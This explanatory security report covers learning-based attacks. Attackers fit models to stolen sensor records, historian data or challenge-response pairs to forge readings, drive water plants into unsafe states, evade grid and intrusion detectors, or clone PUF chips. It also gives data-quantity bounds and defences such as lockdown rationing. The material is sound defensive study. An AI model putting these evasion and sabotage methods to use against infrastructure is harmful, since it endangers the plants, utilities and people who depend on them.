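# Protecting training and operational data from attackers who would learn from it

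## What target data is and why attackers want it

An attacker who steals several months of a factory's sensor records can train a model on them to predict how the factory would respond to a command, then use the model to rehearse sabotage without touching a real machine. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) describes how researchers built such a model of an experimental water-treatment plant using only the plant's data historian, the database in which an industrial site stores its sensor readings, commands and operator actions.

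The factory thief is mounting a learning-based attack, in which the attacker fits a model to data and uses it to plan or carry out the attack. *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) introduced the problem under that name for a simple automated plant. The attacker in that study first learns how the plant behaves, then overrides its controls while sending the controller fake sensor readings that look normal.

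Many attacks don't need such a model. NotPetya, a malicious program that did billions of dollars of damage in 2017, spread through thousands of networks using a common password-stealing tool and a known software flaw, according to *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020). Hiding a company's sensor records would not have slowed it. In ordinary espionage, a spy who steals aircraft plans wants the plans themselves, whereas a thief who steals a factory's sensor readings wants to learn about the machinery from thousands of them together.

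Training data is the set of examples used to fit a machine-learning model. Operational data is what a system records or handles while it runs, such as sensor readings and logs in a factory, or prompts and outputs in a chatbot. Target data is data that the system or person under attack produces or uses, or data that closely resembles it. These categories can overlap. For example, a pressure reading is operational data to the plant that logs it, training data when an engineer fits a maintenance model to it, and target data to anyone who wants to attack the plant.

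The overlap matters because legitimate uses of machine learning gather scattered readings into one place. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cyber-defence agency CISA and its partners in six other countries warn that pooling a site's operational data creates its own risk, since attackers can use the pool to aim for a more precise physical effect. New Zealand's cyber-security centre, NCSC-NZ, covers the data for training, testing and operating an AI system together in *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025).

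### Fitting a model, and fitting it to the wrong data

A model is a rule with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Suppose an engineer guesses that the pressure in a pipe depends on the speed of a pump by the rule

pressure = a × speed + b.

Fitting the model means finding the values of a and b that make the rule's predictions agree as closely as possible with the recorded pressures. The computer measures the error on each record, averages the errors, and adjusts a and b until the average stops falling. In symbols, for records (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) and parameters w, it looks for the w that minimises

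L(D, w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, xᵢ, w),

where D is the whole set of records and ℓ is the error, or loss, on one of them. A neural network has far more parameters than the pump rule and can follow much more tangled relationships, but it too gets its parameters by driving down a loss on examples.

Everything such a model can predict therefore comes from its records and the form of the rule. If the records show 2 bar at 1,000 revolutions per minute and 3 bar at 1,500, the fitted rule has a = 0.002 and b = 0, and it predicts 4 bar at 2,000. A second plant with wider pipes might reach only 2.5 bar at that speed. The rule fits its own records perfectly, but its prediction is 1.5 bar too high for the second plant, and a person relying on that prediction could not detect the error from the number alone. An attacker who used the rule to forge readings for the second plant would produce readings that its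 operators had never seen.

Cary and Cebul point out that a company may make the same product by the same process at two sites and still run very different control systems, because the floor layout, local regulations and machine makers differ. Even at one site, data goes out of date. CISA warns that an industrial AI model can lose accuracy when it meets conditions absent from its original training data, for instance after a change to the production process. This is a problem for the plant's own engineers too, but they can collect new records, which a thief with one old copy cannot do.

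Hiding only some of the data can still help a defender. An attacker who has plenty of data, but from the wrong plant or the wrong year, may fail or be detected.

### What the attacker knows

When the target is itself a machine-learning model, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe the attacker's knowledge in four parts:

- the training data, D;
- the feature set, X, meaning the properties of each example that the model takes as input (for an image, usually its pixels);
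- the learning algorithm, f, together with the loss that it minimises;
- the parameters, w, that come out of training.

They write the whole as κ = (D, X, f, w). An attacker who holds all four knows the model completely.

The parameters, w, differ from the other components because training computes them from the data, the features and the algorithm. An attacker who has stolen the training data and knows the features and the algorithm can repeat the computation and get the same parameters, or close ones if training involves chance. A company that secures its model file but leaves the training data on a poorly guarded server can therefore still lose most of the file's value.

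An attacker who cannot get the original training data can use similar data instead. In the setting that Demontis and colleagues consider most realistic, the attacker knows the features X but not the training data D or the type of learning algorithm, and cannot send inputs to the target. The attacker collects a substitute dataset D̂, ideally from the same source as D, chooses a learning algorithm f̂, and trains a surrogate model with parameters ŵ. The attacker's knowledge is then κ̂ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), where a hat marks each part the attacker had to approximate. The attacker prepares an attack on the surrogate and hopes it transfers, meaning that it also works against the real target.

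This can work even though ŵ need not match w number for number, because two datasets from the same source share regularities that both models have learned. The surrogate is useful to the extent that the same small changes to an input push both models toward wrong answers. According to the same analysis, transfer also depends on how sensitive the target is to small changes and how complex the surrogate is, and experiments with surrogates support this.

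Authors label these situations differently. The US standards body NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge beyond query access, the ability to send inputs to the target's model and see its outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, and a common assumption is that the attacker knows the features and holds data distributed identically to the training data. Demontis and colleagues call a similar situation black-box. It is therefore safer to ask which of the four parts an attacker holds than to rely on these labels.

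### What the attacker copies

A learning-based attack copies a physical process, a machine-learning model, or a person's habits.

For a physical process, the useful data is the record of commands and how the machinery responded. CISA distinguishes engineering documents, such as network diagrams, asset inventories and schematics, which keep their value for years, from measurements such as voltage, temperature, pressure and flow, which seem short-lived but can reveal how a system behaves. For example, an attacker could learn from a schematic which pump feeds which tank, and from the measurements how quickly the tank fills. If a company trains a model on the measurements, the model can preserve them in statistical form, so they may last longer than the company expects.

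An attacker who targets a machine-learning model wants a private copy to practise on. If the model is a filter that blocks malicious software, the attacker can use the copy to find out what would get past the filter, without making a series of suspicious failed attempts on the real one. The attacker can build the copy from the filter's training data, similar data from elsewhere, or answers collected by querying the filter.

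People's habits also leave data that attackers can learn from. Buchanan and colleagues illustrate the difference between programming and learning with a program that guesses passwords. A programmer could write the rules by hand, such as trying dictionary words or replacing "S" with "$". Alternatively, the program could take in a list of common passwords, learn which combinations of characters occur most often, and keep improving as new breaches add to the list. They add that the hand-written rules would do better for an attacker who is after a few accounts and can make only a few guesses, because the program would not get enough data to improve. This limit applies well beyond passwords. Messages are another source of data, since a collection of someone's emails shows whom they write to and how.

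### Records and patterns

An attacker can learn two kinds of fact from a dataset. A record-level secret is a fact about one entry, such as whether a given patient is in a hospital's database. A population-level pattern is a regularity across the dataset, such as how a pump's speed affects pressure.

Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that drawing statistical inferences about people is science, not "a privacy compromise". Learning from medical data that smoking causes cancer, and then applying that finding to a particular smoker, is different from learning the medical details of a patient in the data. They also give the example of predicting a woman's ethnicity from her name and neighbourhood. If she moved across the country, the prediction would change though her ethnicity would not, which shows that the prediction was a statement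 about names and places.

This is a persuasive account of privacy, but it doesn't help a factory owner, because an attacker who wants to copy a physical process is after population-level patterns, and any one reading is close to worthless to them. Someone building a surrogate of a machine-learning model likewise needs the general relation between inputs and answers. Other attackers on such models do want record-level secrets. NIST lists membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data, separately from property inference, which seeks facts about the training data as a whole.

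Attackers who target people want both general patterns and specific records. A password guesser starts from patterns across millions of users, but the most valuable single item may be one of the victim's old passwords. An impersonator also needs patterns, but the "population" is one person's messages. *SoK* (2022), a survey of privacy attacks on machine learning, describes a related in-between case, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a person contributed to a training set while knowing only what that person's data tends to look like, not the actual records.

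Patterns are harder to protect than records. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, observe that attacks which infer the statistical properties of a training set are hard to distinguish from the purpose of machine learning, which is to capture such properties. A hospital can often hide one patient's record and keep its data useful to researchers, but a plant that hid the relation between pump speed and pressure would also hide it from its own maintenance model. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one record can change what a data owner releases, so it suits secrets in single records far better than secrets in patterns.

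In this report, "leakage" means the disclosure of data, or facts about data, to someone who should not have them. Many machine-learning researchers instead use "data leakage" for an experimental mistake in which information from the test data gets into the training set and makes a model look better than it is. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) is about that mistake, not disclosure.

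### The argument from scarce data

If learning-based attacks need target data, a shortage of it should hold attackers back. The best-known statement of this view comes from Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who argued in November 2020 that many machine-learning techniques require plentiful, well-structured training data. In a cyber attack, much of that data has to come from reconnaissance, the stage at which the attacker studies the target. Defences that deny the attacker large amounts of this data therefore limit what the attacker can do with machine learning. For example, an intruder who wants to hide among a network's normal traffic has to learn what that traffic looks like, which the defender already knows.

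They called the attacker's position a "chicken vs egg dilemma" because the attacker must break into the network to get the data, and by then often has enough of a foothold that machine learning would add little. They also noted that researchers had few large public datasets on cyber operations, and that states could build their own only by spending considerable money and time.

The dilemma is real, but it is weaker where a supplier or cloud service holds a less protected copy of the data. It is also weaker where most of the work comes after the break-in, as in a factory. Cary and Cebul, writing for CSET, report that intruders have spent as long as seven months inside industrial networks before striking, largely because they had to work out how the process ran. A model fitted to stolen records could shorten that work, so they advise plants to protect the data historian.

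The 2020 argument was also a judgement about the machine learning of its day. It included a caveat that the barriers might fall, and an observation that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released that year, could already imitate a writer's style after seeing only a few examples. GPT-3 was an early pretrained model, meaning that its developer had trained it on a vast general collection of data before any user touched it. With such a model, an attacker who wants a convincing email no longer has to collect many messages to teach a program how people write, and needs only the details that make the message fit its recipient.

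British government assessments show the same change. In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected that only attackers with good training data, expertise and resources would be able to use AI in more sophisticated ways. It also expected attackers to train AI models on the data they stole, which could help them with later attacks. In May 2025 the NCSC still thought that only highly capable states could exploit AI fully in the near term, partly because of the training data required. But it was almost certain that most other groups would use commercial and open-source models, so they would not have to collect training data themselves.

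*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) goes further and treats cyber conflict as a field where useful data is easy to get through normal operations, deliberate experiments or programs that practise against themselves. That is plausible for anything an attacker can copy and practise against indefinitely, such as a common web server. But an attacker cannot generate the pressure records of a particular waterworks, or its manager's private correspondence, by experimenting at home.

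## How much data an attack needs

An attacker who has to take data from the target can stop collecting once the fitted model is accurate enough to get past the defender's check. The amount of data needed depends mainly on how many unknown numbers the model contains, how noisy the records are and how much error the check tolerates. It is easiest to calculate for a plant with a single unknown number.

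### A plant with one unknown number

The plant in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* follows the rule

X(k+1) = a·X(k) + U(k) + W(k).

X(k) is the state of the plant at time step k, for instance how far the water in a tank stands above its target level. U(k) is the controller's adjustment, and W(k) is a random disturbance that averages zero. The number a describes how the plant behaves without control. If a = 0.5, half of any deviation remains one step later. If a = 1.2, a deviation grows by a fifth at every step until the controller corrects it.

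The controller knows a. The attacker knows the form of the rule and the usual size of the disturbances, and can see every sensor reading and every command, but does not know a.

For the first L steps the attacker only watches. Each step supplies one equation, because the new reading minus the command, X(k+1) − U(k), equals a·X(k) plus a disturbance. Without disturbances a single step would give a away. With them the attacker has to fit a value, â, and the study uses least squares, which chooses the â that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The error left over is

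â − a = Σ W(k)X(k) / Σ X(k)².

The error tends to shrink as L grows, because the disturbances in the numerator are positive about as often as negative and largely cancel, while the squares in the denominator are never negative and so cannot cancel.

The attacker then takes over the controls and sends the controller fake readings, V(k), computed from the same rule but with â in place of a and new random disturbances, W̃(k).

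The controller can check these readings because it knows both a and its own commands. It subtracts the predictable part of each reading, and on a genuine reading only the disturbance remains. On an invented one the remainder is

V(k+1) − a·V(k) − U(k) = W̃(k) + (â − a)·V(k).

The attacker draws the invented disturbance W̃(k) from the same distribution as the real one, so the only trace of the attack is the last term, the estimation error multiplied by the reading. If â equalled a, the invented readings would be statistically identical to real ones, and no test of them could reveal the attack.

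The detector in the study squares the remainders, averages them, and raises an alarm if the average differs from the normal variance of the disturbances by more than a tolerance, δ. Over a long test, the attacker's error adds (â − a)²/β to that average, where 1/β is the average square of the invented readings. The attacker escapes detection if the addition is smaller than δ, which is the same as

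|â − a| < √(δβ).

### A floor and a ceiling on the attacker's chances

For an attacker who uses least squares, the study proves that the chance of deceiving the detector over a long test is at least

1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(L/2).

L is the number of steps watched, and δβ is the square of the largest error that goes unnoticed. The floor rises as either increases.

In one of the study's examples, δ = 0.1 and β = 1.1, so δβ = 0.11 and the attacker's estimate of a can be off by up to 0.33 in either direction. Below 14 steps the formula gives a negative number, which provides no information. It gives about 0.30 at L = 20, 0.85 at L = 50 and 0.99 at L = 100, so a hundred readings and their corresponding commands are enough for almost certain success against this plant.

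The true chance can be higher than the floor. In the study's simulations of a similar plant, an attacker who learned from 8 steps fooled the detector more often than one who recorded and replayed 20 steps, even though the formula guarantees nothing at 8 steps.

The detector in the worked example is also lenient. The disturbances have a variance of 0.16, so with δ = 0.1 the detector accepts any average between 0.06 and 0.26. With a tolerance ten times smaller, the formula gives no guarantee below 127 steps, and the attacker needs about 477 steps instead of 50 for a floor of 0.85. The amount of data the attacker needs is thus roughly inversely proportional to the tolerance.

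With a strict tolerance, ordinary disturbances will sometimes set off the alarm. The study's upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 3σ⁴/(δ²T), where δ is the tolerance, σ² is the variance of the disturbances and T is the length of the test. To keep the same bound with a tenth of the tolerance, the defender has to test for a hundred times as long, and an attacker who has already taken over can do damage in the meantime.

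A floor cannot tell a defender when the data is too scarce for any attack to work. For that the study derives a ceiling. It supposes that a is equally likely to lie anywhere between −R and R, and that the attacker knows R. Then no attacker who forges readings in this way can deceive the detector with a probability above

(I + 1) / log₂(R/√(δβ)),

where I is the information, in bits, that the observed readings and commands carry about a. One bit is enough to halve the range in which a might lie. The denominator is roughly the number of bits it takes to locate a to within the error that goes unnoticed, so the formula compares what the data reveals with what the attacker has to find out. It makes no assumption about how the attacker learns, and therefore covers every learning method, including any that nobody has invented yet.

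The ceiling is very loose. With R = 0.9 and δβ = 0.11, the denominator is 1.44. For an attacker who has seen no data (I = 0), the ceiling is 0.69. But that attacker can only guess, and a guess of a = 0 succeeds only if a lies within 0.33 of zero, which has a probability of 0.37. Once the data carries more than 0.44 bits, the ceiling is above 1 and no longer limits the attacker's chance of success.

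The ceiling is more useful when the attacker starts out knowing less. With R = 10, a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time, the ceiling is 20%, and no attacker can be certain of success with less than 3.9 bits. The ceiling could help the owner of an unusual machine, but it gives little assurance when textbook physics already narrows down how the equipment behaves.

Real plants have many unknown numbers. The study extends the lower bound, but not the upper bound, to plants with several linked variables, where the unknown number *a* becomes a matrix. Its simulated plant had two variables, and so four unknown numbers. An attacker who learned from 40 steps did better there than one who replayed a 50-step recording.

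When a process has several variables, even a large set of records may also fail to reveal some of the numbers. If the controls never disturb one part of the process, the records don't show how that part responds. Engineers call controls that disturb every part "persistently exciting". An attacker could therefore learn less from a year of steady running than from one day that includes a shutdown and a restart. Adding a noise signal to the commands can slow the learning further. To judge how exposed a plant is, a defender needs to know what happened during the leaked period as well as how long it lasted.

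### A power grid with hundreds of unknown numbers

A grid operator cannot observe the whole grid directly, so it estimates the grid's state, such as the voltages at its nodes, from many noisy measurements. *Learning Requirements for Stealth Attacks* (Sun, Esnaola and colleagues, 2019) analyses an attacker who alters those measurements so that the operator learns as little as possible about the true state and the altered measurements look statistically normal. In the paper's theory, the best attack minimises the sum of two measures, one of how much the operator still learns and one of how abnormal the measurements look.

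To find that attack, the attacker needs only one thing from the grid's past records: the covariance matrix of the state variables. This is a table of how much each variable fluctuates and how strongly each pair of variables rises and falls together. For 30 variables it has 465 different entries. The attacker estimates the table from K past snapshots of the grid as

S = (1/(K−1)) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where xᵢ is the column of values in snapshot i. An attack built on S is on average worse than one built on the true matrix, but its performance approaches the optimum as K grows.

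The matrix's eigenvalues show how quickly the estimate improves. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one particular combination of the variables. Suppose that every combination really has a variance of 1, so that a perfect estimate would have all its eigenvalues equal to 1. For N variables, Sun and colleagues show that the smallest estimated eigenvalue is on average at least

(1 − √(N/(K−1)))²

and the largest is on average at most

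(1 + √(N/(K−1)))² + 1/(K−1).

With 30 variables and K − 1 = 120, the square root is 0.5 and the limits are 0.25 and 2.25. The attacker could estimate that one combination of voltages fluctuates a quarter as much as it really does, and that another fluctuates more than twice as much as it really does. With 25 times the data (K − 1 = 3,000), the square root is five times smaller, at 0.1, and the limits narrow to 0.81 and 1.21.

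N and K appear in the formula almost entirely as a ratio, so a grid with 300 variables needs about 30,000 snapshots for the same accuracy. The formula assumes that the snapshots are independent. A grid that stored one every five minutes would have 3,000 after ten and a half days, but neighbouring snapshots would be much alike, so a real attacker would probably need a longer record.

An attacker can need more data to learn one grid than another of the same size. In simulations on a standard 30-node model grid, Sun, Esnaola and colleagues (*Information-Theoretic Attacks in the Smart Grid*, 2017) found that the attacker needed more snapshots when the state variables were strongly correlated. At one of the noise levels they tried, an attacker with perfect knowledge did almost equally well under weak and strong correlation, so the difference there came from having to learn from data.

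These numbers assume that the attacker already knows the matrix that connects the grid's state to its measurements, which follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Three thousand snapshots is therefore an estimate for an attacker who also has the engineering documents, though in some grid attacks the attacker can learn without the layout. Both papers also assume that the state variables follow a bell curve, and their simulations use an invented covariance matrix with a simple pattern, not one from a working grid.

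### Chips that a model can imitate

In hardware security, researchers have counted how much data attacks used. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a chip whose behaviour depends on tiny manufacturing variations that even its maker cannot reproduce. A server sends the chip a string of bits, called the challenge, and the chip returns a response that should be unique to it. The server then compares this response with one it recorded before the chip left the factory. An attacker who collects enough challenge-response pairs can fit a model to them and use it to impersonate the chip.

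In the basic design, the arbiter PUF, two electrical signals race through a row of stages. Each bit of the challenge sets the signals' path through one stage, and the one-bit response records which signal arrived first. A chip with 64 stages accepts 2⁶⁴ different challenges, about 18 billion billion, which is too many for anyone to record every response. But the small delays in the stages determine every response, and 65 numbers are enough to describe those delays, so an attacker has to learn only those numbers.

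Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, measured how many challenge-response pairs an attacker needs to learn to predict an arbiter PUF's answers. They also attacked a stronger design, in which several arbiter PUFs receive the same challenge and the chip releases only one combined answer, which is 1 if an odd number of the individual answers are 1 and 0 otherwise. They ran these attacks on a desktop computer that cost less than 1,000 euros.

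| Chip design | Correct predictions | Pairs used | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter PUF, 64 stages | 95% | 640 | 0.01 seconds |
| One arbiter PUF, 64 stages | 99% | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds |
| One arbiter PUF, 64 stages | 99.9% | 18,050 | 0.6 seconds |
| One arbiter PUF, 128 stages | 99% | 5,570 | 0.51 seconds |
| Four combined, 64 stages | 99% | 12,000 | 3 min 42 s |
| Five combined, 64 stages | 99% | 80,000 | 2 h 8 min |
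| Six combined, 64 stages | 99% | 200,000 | 31 hours |
| Five combined, 128 stages | 99% | 500,000 | 16 h 36 min |

For a single arbiter PUF with k stages and a share ε of wrong predictions, Rührmair and colleagues summarise the results as

number of pairs ≈ 0.5·(k + 1)/ε.

For 64 stages and 5% errors this gives 650 pairs, close to the 640 in the table. At 0.1% errors it gives 32,500, well above the measured 18,050, so the estimate is only a rough guide. As with the grid, the data needed grows in proportion to the number of unknowns.

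An attacker rarely needs the highest accuracy. About 5% of a real 64-stage chip's answers change when the temperature changes by 45°C, so a server that rejected every mismatch would lock out genuine chips. An imitation that is right 95% of the time can therefore pass, and building one takes only 640 pairs. The server's allowance for mismatches helps this attacker in the same way that δ helps the attacker of the plant.

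For the combined designs, an attack is more likely to succeed the more pairs it has, but there is no fixed threshold. The fitting procedure often gets stuck and has to restart from a different point, and more data makes a good starting point more likely. With four arbiter PUFs of 128 stages, 0.6% of attempts succeeded on 24,000 pairs, 12.4% on 50,000 and all on 200,000. An attacker who is short of data can partly compensate with more computing time, which has become much cheaper since 2010.

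An attacker also needs less data if they can choose the challenges. In another kind of chip, the ring-oscillator PUF, each challenge picks two of the chip's oscillators and the response shows which is faster. For a chip with 256 oscillators, an eavesdropper who saw random challenges needed 14,060 challenge-response pairs to predict 99% of the responses. An attacker who chooses the challenges can sort the oscillators by speed with about 2,000 comparisons and then predict every later response.

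Rührmair and colleagues computed their pairs from a mathematical model of the chips. When they flipped some of the responses to imitate measurement errors, the attack on combined designs still worked with around three to four times as many pairs. In *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues later repeated the work with pairs from real chips and got very similar results.

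### Rationing the pairs

Most of these chips run at a few megahertz and respond to queries from anyone, so an attacker who has one briefly can collect many challenge-response pairs. *A Lockdown Technique to Prevent Machine Learning on PUFs for Lightweight Authentication*, by Yu, Hiller and colleagues, leaves the circuit unchanged and limits the number of responses available.

Before the chip leaves the factory, the server records a long response to each of a fixed number of challenges and splits each response into two halves. To check the chip later, the server sends a challenge together with the first half of the response. The chip computes the first half itself and releases the second half only if the two versions of the first half agree closely enough. The server then checks the second half against its record. An attacker can send the chip as many challenges as they like, but can't get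 a new second half without the matching first half, which only the server has. The attacker's data is therefore limited to what the server has disclosed in genuine checks.

The designer can now set the number of checks so that the total stays below what an attack needs. Yu and colleagues suggest ten checks for goods that pass through a supply chain and a thousand for a disposable wristband at a conference.

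To find the limit, the researchers attacked the chips themselves. They used a version that is harder to learn because each of the combined arbiter PUFs gets its own challenge. With four combined, the attack worked on 9,000 challenge-response pairs and failed on 8,500. With five, it worked on 200,000 and failed on 100,000. With six, it failed even on 16 million. These attempts took more than a hundred days of computing in total. The researchers used the best method they knew of, so the failures don't prove that a better method would fail too.

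The history of these chips is a reason for caution. *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* reports that when the first modelling attacks appeared in 2004, researchers thought simple additions, such as combining several arbiter PUFs, would stop them, but that better learning methods then broke designs with up to five combined.

A later attack lowered the requirement much further by repeating the same challenge and using the variation in the answers as extra information. Against chips that combine eight arbiter PUFs, it took 300,000 pairs on a 128-stage version, while an attack that didn't use this variation took 40 million on a 64-stage version. If each half of a response has 1,000 bits, every check reveals 2,000 pairs, so a limit of 300,000 allows fewer than 150 checks. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second version of the protocol, in which the chip contributes a random number to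 each challenge so that an attacker cannot repeat one. They estimate that this version supports 10,000 checks on a chip with eight combined PUFs.

They also describe a chip that draws each bit of its response from a separate memory cell. If the cells are independent, the bits already disclosed carry no information about the remaining ones, so no learning method can predict them. However, the chip has to be large because it needs new cells for every check. A thousand checks take 640,000 memory cells, with an area equal to about 960,000 simple logic gates, while the delay stages of a four-way arbiter design take about 1,000. The arbiter design is small because all its responses depend on the same few delays, but this also allows an attacker to learn it.

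Lockdown works because every new answer depends on a server that keeps count. The server has to keep a counter and stored records for each chip, and the owner has to replace the chip when its checks run out. The plant and the grid have no such server. A controller issues a command at every step, and an eavesdropper on the network can collect them all, so in the worked example a hundred steps would provide enough data for a near-certain attack on the plant. A grid's snapshots build up in its archives in the same way.

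In all three cases, rationing data protects the target only while the total disclosed stays below the amount an attack needs. For a system that does not change, that total never goes down, and an attacker can combine data from separate leaks. The amount needed can fall without warning when someone finds a better learning method, as it did for the eight-way chips. A defender who rations data should keep the total, including everything that has already leaked, well below the smallest amount known to be enough for an attack.

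## Attacks on industrial plants and power grids

An industrial control system is the equipment and software that run a physical process, such as treating water or moving gas through a pipeline. Engineers call it operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from the information technology in a company's offices. Sensors take measurements, such as the pressure in a pipe. Controllers, which are small specialised computers, read the measurements and send commands to actuators, the pumps, valves and heaters that change the process. Operators monitor the system on screens and can change the controllers' settings. They also decide which readings, commands and setting changes to store in a database called the data historian, and how often.

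Attackers usually break into the office network first, then cross into the control network. To cause a particular kind of damage, they then need what engineers call process comprehension, a nearly complete understanding of how the plant works. In Cary and Cebul's example, an attacker who wants to burst a pipeline has to know how much pressure it can take, which pumps serve that stretch of pipe, how those pumps receive commands and which safety devices would intervene.

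Little of this knowledge carries over from one site to the next. Ten companies held 67% of the world market for factory automation in 2019, so many plants use the same controllers, but one plant may use them to fill tanks and another to heat metal. In 2017, attackers targeted a safety device at an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia. About 18,000 other sites used the same device, but the malware would have needed changes to work at any of them. It did not work properly even at the intended plant, where a programming error made the device shut the plant down safely before the attackers could take control.

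### The case for stealing the historian

Attackers can avoid such mistakes by rehearsing on a copy of the target, though few can afford one. The team behind Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, reportedly tested it on many of the machines used in uranium enrichment.

A model fitted to the historian's records could serve as a cheap substitute. Cary and Cebul expect that attackers who use one would still have to collect a lot of data, but would spend less time piecing it together. That would hurt defenders, because a long reconnaissance gives them more chances to notice an intruder. Cary and Cebul want the US government to send specialist teams into industrial networks to look for intruders during reconnaissance, and those teams would have less time if it were shorter.

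They suggest that operators protect the historian by following existing federal guidance and working with CISA and the National Security Agency, whose security tools for classified networks are also available to operators of critical infrastructure. Separate network zones and one-way links can also protect it.

Cary and Cebul cautioned that a thief with a good model must still get the data out unnoticed, write code for the obscure protocols that industrial machines use, and plant that code in the right places. They therefore expected the technique to "make the good attackers better," helping only states that could already attack industrial systems.

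The historian's records also have gaps. If the pressure has never exceeded 8 bar, the records do not show the effect of a mechanical relief valve that opens at 10 bar. A model fitted to them would predict that the pressure keeps rising past 10 bar, and an attacker who trusted it would be wrong about the most important moment of the attack, when the valve opens.

### A model of a water-treatment plant

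Much of this argument rests on an experiment in Singapore, at two small working plants that researchers built for security studies. One treats water in six stages, has 42 sensors and actuators, and produces about five gallons of drinking water a minute. The other distributes water from two large tanks to six consumer tanks. In *Learning-Guided Network Fuzzing for Testing Cyber-Physical System Defences*, Chen, Poskitt and colleagues (2019) set out to generate attacks automatically, so that plant owners could test their defences without hiring experts to devise attacks.

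The models learned from the data historians' logs of normal operation, which had one record per second. The logs used for training covered four days at the treatment plant, or about 346,000 records, and six days at the distribution plant. Each model took the current sensor readings and proposed settings for all the actuators, and predicted the sensor readings shortly afterwards. On days left out of the training, 94% to 97% of the predictions were within 5% of the real value. The slower of the two kinds of model took about two days to train on a single consumer graphics card.

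The treatment plant's actuators have 2²⁶ possible settings, about 67 million. A search program proposed settings, used the model to predict their effects, and applied the one predicted to bring a chosen sensor closest to its safety limit. If the plant stopped moving towards the limit, the program searched again. The attacker in this experiment therefore needed live access to the plant as well as old records. The researchers also assumed the attacker could read every sensor, send any command to any actuator, and block genuine commands.

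The program drove the two plants into 27 different unsafe states. To find out how much the models contributed, the researchers also tried ten random settings without a model, holding each for twenty minutes.

| Unsafe state | Reached with a model | Reached by random settings | Typical time with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water flow too high or too low | 13 | 8 | 5 to 21 seconds |
| Pressure out of range | 1 | 0 | 11 to 14 seconds |
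| Tank too full | 4 | 1 | 6 to 15 minutes |
| Tank too empty | 3 | 0 | 9 to 13 minutes |
| One consumer's supply cut, others unaffected | 6 | 0 | 15 to 16 seconds |

Random settings reached a third of the unsafe states, so hiding the historian's data would not have prevented those. Random settings did worst on goals that required precision. Cutting off one consumer without disturbing the other five required both a model and a search method that improves on its best guesses. A model combined with random guessing failed.

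The paper on this experiment reports 27 unsafe states in two physical plants, and only four of them are overfull tanks. Cary and Cebul summarise it as 27 ways to overflow a simulated tank, which is too narrow, since the same records helped with several kinds of damage. The attacks also worked on real water and real pumps.

Some attacks failed, with several tanks moving towards their limits but not crossing them within twenty minutes. Chen and colleagues suspect that the logs contained too little relevant behaviour for the model to predict those tanks well. This explanation fits the point that steady running reveals less about a plant than disturbances do.

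The treatment plant also had a monitoring system that checked whether its readings were consistent with each other, such as whether water was flowing when a valve was open. No attack reached an unsafe state without setting off an alarm when all the checks were on, but two did when only the checks based on physical laws were on. Knowing how to cause damage evidently doesn't mean knowing how to hide it. Alarms would help more with attacks on tanks, which give operators minutes to respond, than with attacks on flows, which give them only seconds.

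The plants were much smaller than a city's waterworks, and Chen and colleagues say their results may not hold for larger plants. According to Cary and Cebul, the treatment plant also lacked mechanical protection that works independently of the network, such as a pressure-relief valve. At a real plant, some of the 27 states might have ended when such a valve opened.

### Getting by with an hour of data

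Four days of complete logs is a lot to steal, so the same group then studied how much an attacker could do without them. In *Active Fuzzing for Testing and Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Xuan and colleagues, 2020), the attacker watches the treatment plant for 40 minutes and fits a rough model. A program then picks the altered network messages that should improve the model most, sends them, observes how the sensors respond and refits the model. Researchers call this active learning.

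After 10 to 45 minutes of such experiments, the better kind of model explained more than 90% of the variation in the sensor it was predicting. Including the 40 minutes of watching, that is 50 to 85 minutes of data instead of four days, roughly 70 to 115 times less. But each model covered only one sensor, and the times for all eight sensors in the study add up to about four hours.

The attacker in this study did not know what the bits in the messages meant. Normal traffic shows which bits tend to change together but not which of them control a pump, so the model learned things from the experiments that it could not learn by observation. For one flow sensor, active learning raised the attack success rate from 0% to 100%. Random changes to the messages never succeeded more than 0.5% of the time.

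Protecting old records, then, is not enough if an intruder can interact with the plant. An intruder who copies a historian's archive can do the rest of the work elsewhere, but one who learns by experiment has to send abnormal messages to a running plant, and each message could raise an alarm. Chen and colleagues so advise keeping the experimental phase short. Their attacker also needs true sensor readings throughout, which the researchers took from the historian. Guarding the historian's live feed would therefore obstruct both methods.

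The researchers also turned the models into anomaly detectors and early-warning systems to defend the same plant. The more expressive models detected both random and known attacks. A plant's owner can build such defences with far more data than a thief is likely to have.

### False readings that stay below the alarm

An attacker can also damage a plant without sending it commands, by feeding its controllers false readings. If a controller receives false readings of low pressure, for example, it will raise the pressure.

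Cary and Cebul describe a 2017 experiment that automated this with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The first produced false sensor readings, and the second stood in for the plant's intrusion detector and tried to tell the false readings from real ones. The researchers trained both on the data passing between the controller and its sensors and actuators, until the false readings stayed below the real detector's alarm threshold.

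The researchers tested the method at a water-treatment plant and a gas pipeline, both built for research. At the plant, false readings changed the dose of treatment chemicals and therefore the water quality. At the pipeline, false readings led the controller to raise the pressure beyond safe limits. Neither attack set off the detector.

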